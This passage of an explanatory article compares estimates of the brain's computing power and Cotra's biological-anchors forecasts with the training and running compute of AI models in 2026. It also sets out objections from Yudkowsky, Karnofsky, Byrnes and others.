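1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This was only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that so little would be enough, because a company could already have tried it for a few million dollars. She gave the anchor a weight of 5 per cent and put its median at 1e27, a thousand times the computation in a lifetime.

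One reason for the extra factor was that AI systems need far more experience than people. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. A newborn may also start with help from evolution, such as some readiness to recognise faces and learn language, which a model has to get from its designers or additional training.

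The post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is more favourable to the lifetime figure. It estimates that a brain uses between 1e23 and 1e25 FLOP in 30 years, and argues that neural networks trained with this much computation already capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. One suggested reason for the gap is memory traffic. A brain uses each synapse's weight where it is stored. The post counts this as another 1e23 to 1e25 bytes of memory operations, probably far more than large neural networks had used in training. A network that matched the brain's FLOP might therefore still perform fewer memory operations.

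A person's learning also takes little computation compared with the work that follows it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million.

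The estimate of training compute depends heavily on the assumed ratio of training compute to the compute used in a year of work. At Byrnes's upper limit of 1e14 FLOP/s, a year of work takes about 3e21 FLOP. If training takes 20 times as much, it needs 6e22 FLOP, which one gaming card could do in 20 years, but at 300 million times as much it needs about 1e30 FLOP.

Existing models fall between these extremes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, because it also involves computing how to change each parameter. That comes to about 2.5e24 FLOP, not counting later stages of training. One copy writing ten tokens a second for a year would use about 8e18 FLOP, so the ratio of training to use is about 300,000. A person would need about 320,000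 years to read the training text, which explains most of the difference from Byrnes's figure for people.

Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap. He reports one suggestion, that a brain as large as ours could benefit from millions of years of learning but people die long before that. He thinks this is at most a small part of the answer, because he doubts the brain has enough memory and because people's skills tend to level off much sooner. He expects the explanation to be mainly in how the brain learns.

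### Objections to forecasting from the brain

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. An estimate of how much computation today's methods need is of little help in predicting what a method nobody has invented would need. On this view, correcting the estimate for idle neurons makes it more precise but still not useful.

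Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions about how people would develop transformative AI that Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on when such AI might arrive. A tenfold error matters less to someone who wants only broad limits.

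According to the retrospective, no new method had displaced the existing ones by 2026, and progress had mostly continued to follow measurable trends. Yudkowsky was still right that Cotra's dates were too late. He had argued that AI would arrive sooner because either existing methods would produce results quickly, as they did, or people unhappy with slow progress would find better methods.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noted that she had little evidence for her rate of algorithmic progress, and that most of it came from a paper about image recognition. He was wrong about which assumption would matter most, but right that one or two growth rates would largely determine the answer. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said he thought the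 model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for some of these rates.

The exact choice of anchors had surprisingly little effect on the forecast. According to the retrospective, keeping only the medium-horizon neural network anchor barely changes the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

Byrnes still expects a new method, and thinks it could need very little hardware. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* discusses an old scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within months or less. He thinks this is possible mainly because the brain learns to do science with a modest amount of computation, so a program that learned in a similar way could too. He concedes that inventors seldom overlook a hugely profitable idea for years, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases.

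On Byrnes's figures, training a human-level AI might take 6e22 FLOP. If the work could be divided efficiently, 240 gaming cards would finish it in a month. DeepSeek used about 40 times as much computation for V4-Flash, so enough hardware for Byrnes's scenario already exists. But his scenario also depends on a learning method that nobody has yet found, and a low estimate of the brain's computing power is only indirect evidence that one exists.

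Opinions still vary widely. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually find a way to run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that such an AI would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high, though the Metaculus question set an easier standard than his.

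### Comparison with AI in late 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In those tests, models could complete tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a full day. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

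Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 1e26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at the time, and most people outside AI companies had assumed that such models needed more training computation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, because the claim covers only most of the models.

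How 1e26 FLOP compares with a human lifetime depends on the brain estimate:

| Brain estimate | FLOP in 32 years | Lifetimes in 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 | 10,000 |
| 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e23 | 1,000 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 | 100 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 | 1 |

If the highest brain estimate in Carlsmith's range is right, Anthropic trained these models with no more computation than one person's brain performs while growing up. Under the lowest estimate, the training could have used up to 10,000 times that much. The same models are compatible with either estimate, so their abilities don't show which is right.

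Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so comparisons with newer models should adjust for progress since then. If algorithms improved threefold each year for six years, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP in 2020. That is 70 times her median for the lifetime anchor, but about 140 times below her median for a neural network with a short horizon. The strongest models already do much of what Cotra associated with transformative AI, including much of the work of programmers, although they have not made the economy grow ten times as fast. Her higher anchors now look far too high for many valuable kinds of work.

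Comparing parameters with synapses also makes the anchors look too high. Cotra estimates that a mouse has about 1e12 synapses, and a person has at least 1e14. Kimi K3 has 2.8e12 parameters, so by this measure it is closer to a mouse than to a person, yet it can write computer programs. Either a parameter can do the work of many synapses, or programming needs only a small part of what a brain stores. Byrnes's view that a person's knowledge would fit into a small fraction of the brain's synapses is consistent with both.

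Running a model also takes little computation. In the same LessWrong thread, Nesov guesses that some of the Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and ten tokens per second, which is much faster than people speak, such a model would use about 9e12 FLOP/s. That is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If the model could do everything a person can, even Carlsmith's lowest estimate would be more than human-level AI needs.

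Besides writing text, a person's brain controls walking and balance and keeps learning throughout the day, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed as people use it. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its speed in FLOP/s understates how much computation it uses on a hard question. It would be fairer to compare the total FLOP each needs to finish the same task, but we don't know how much of a brain's activity contributes to any one task.

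A machine that matched people at every task would set an upper limit on the computing power required. It would not show how much the brain uses, because the brain may do the same work less efficiently. It also would not show that the brain's quiet neurons are unnecessary, because the machine might store the same skills more compactly. A machine that failed would be even weaker evidence, since the fault could lie in its software or training.

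Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms rather than more computing power, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. At the threefold annual rate that Crox found, better algorithms alone make up for a tenfold error in the training estimate in about two years.
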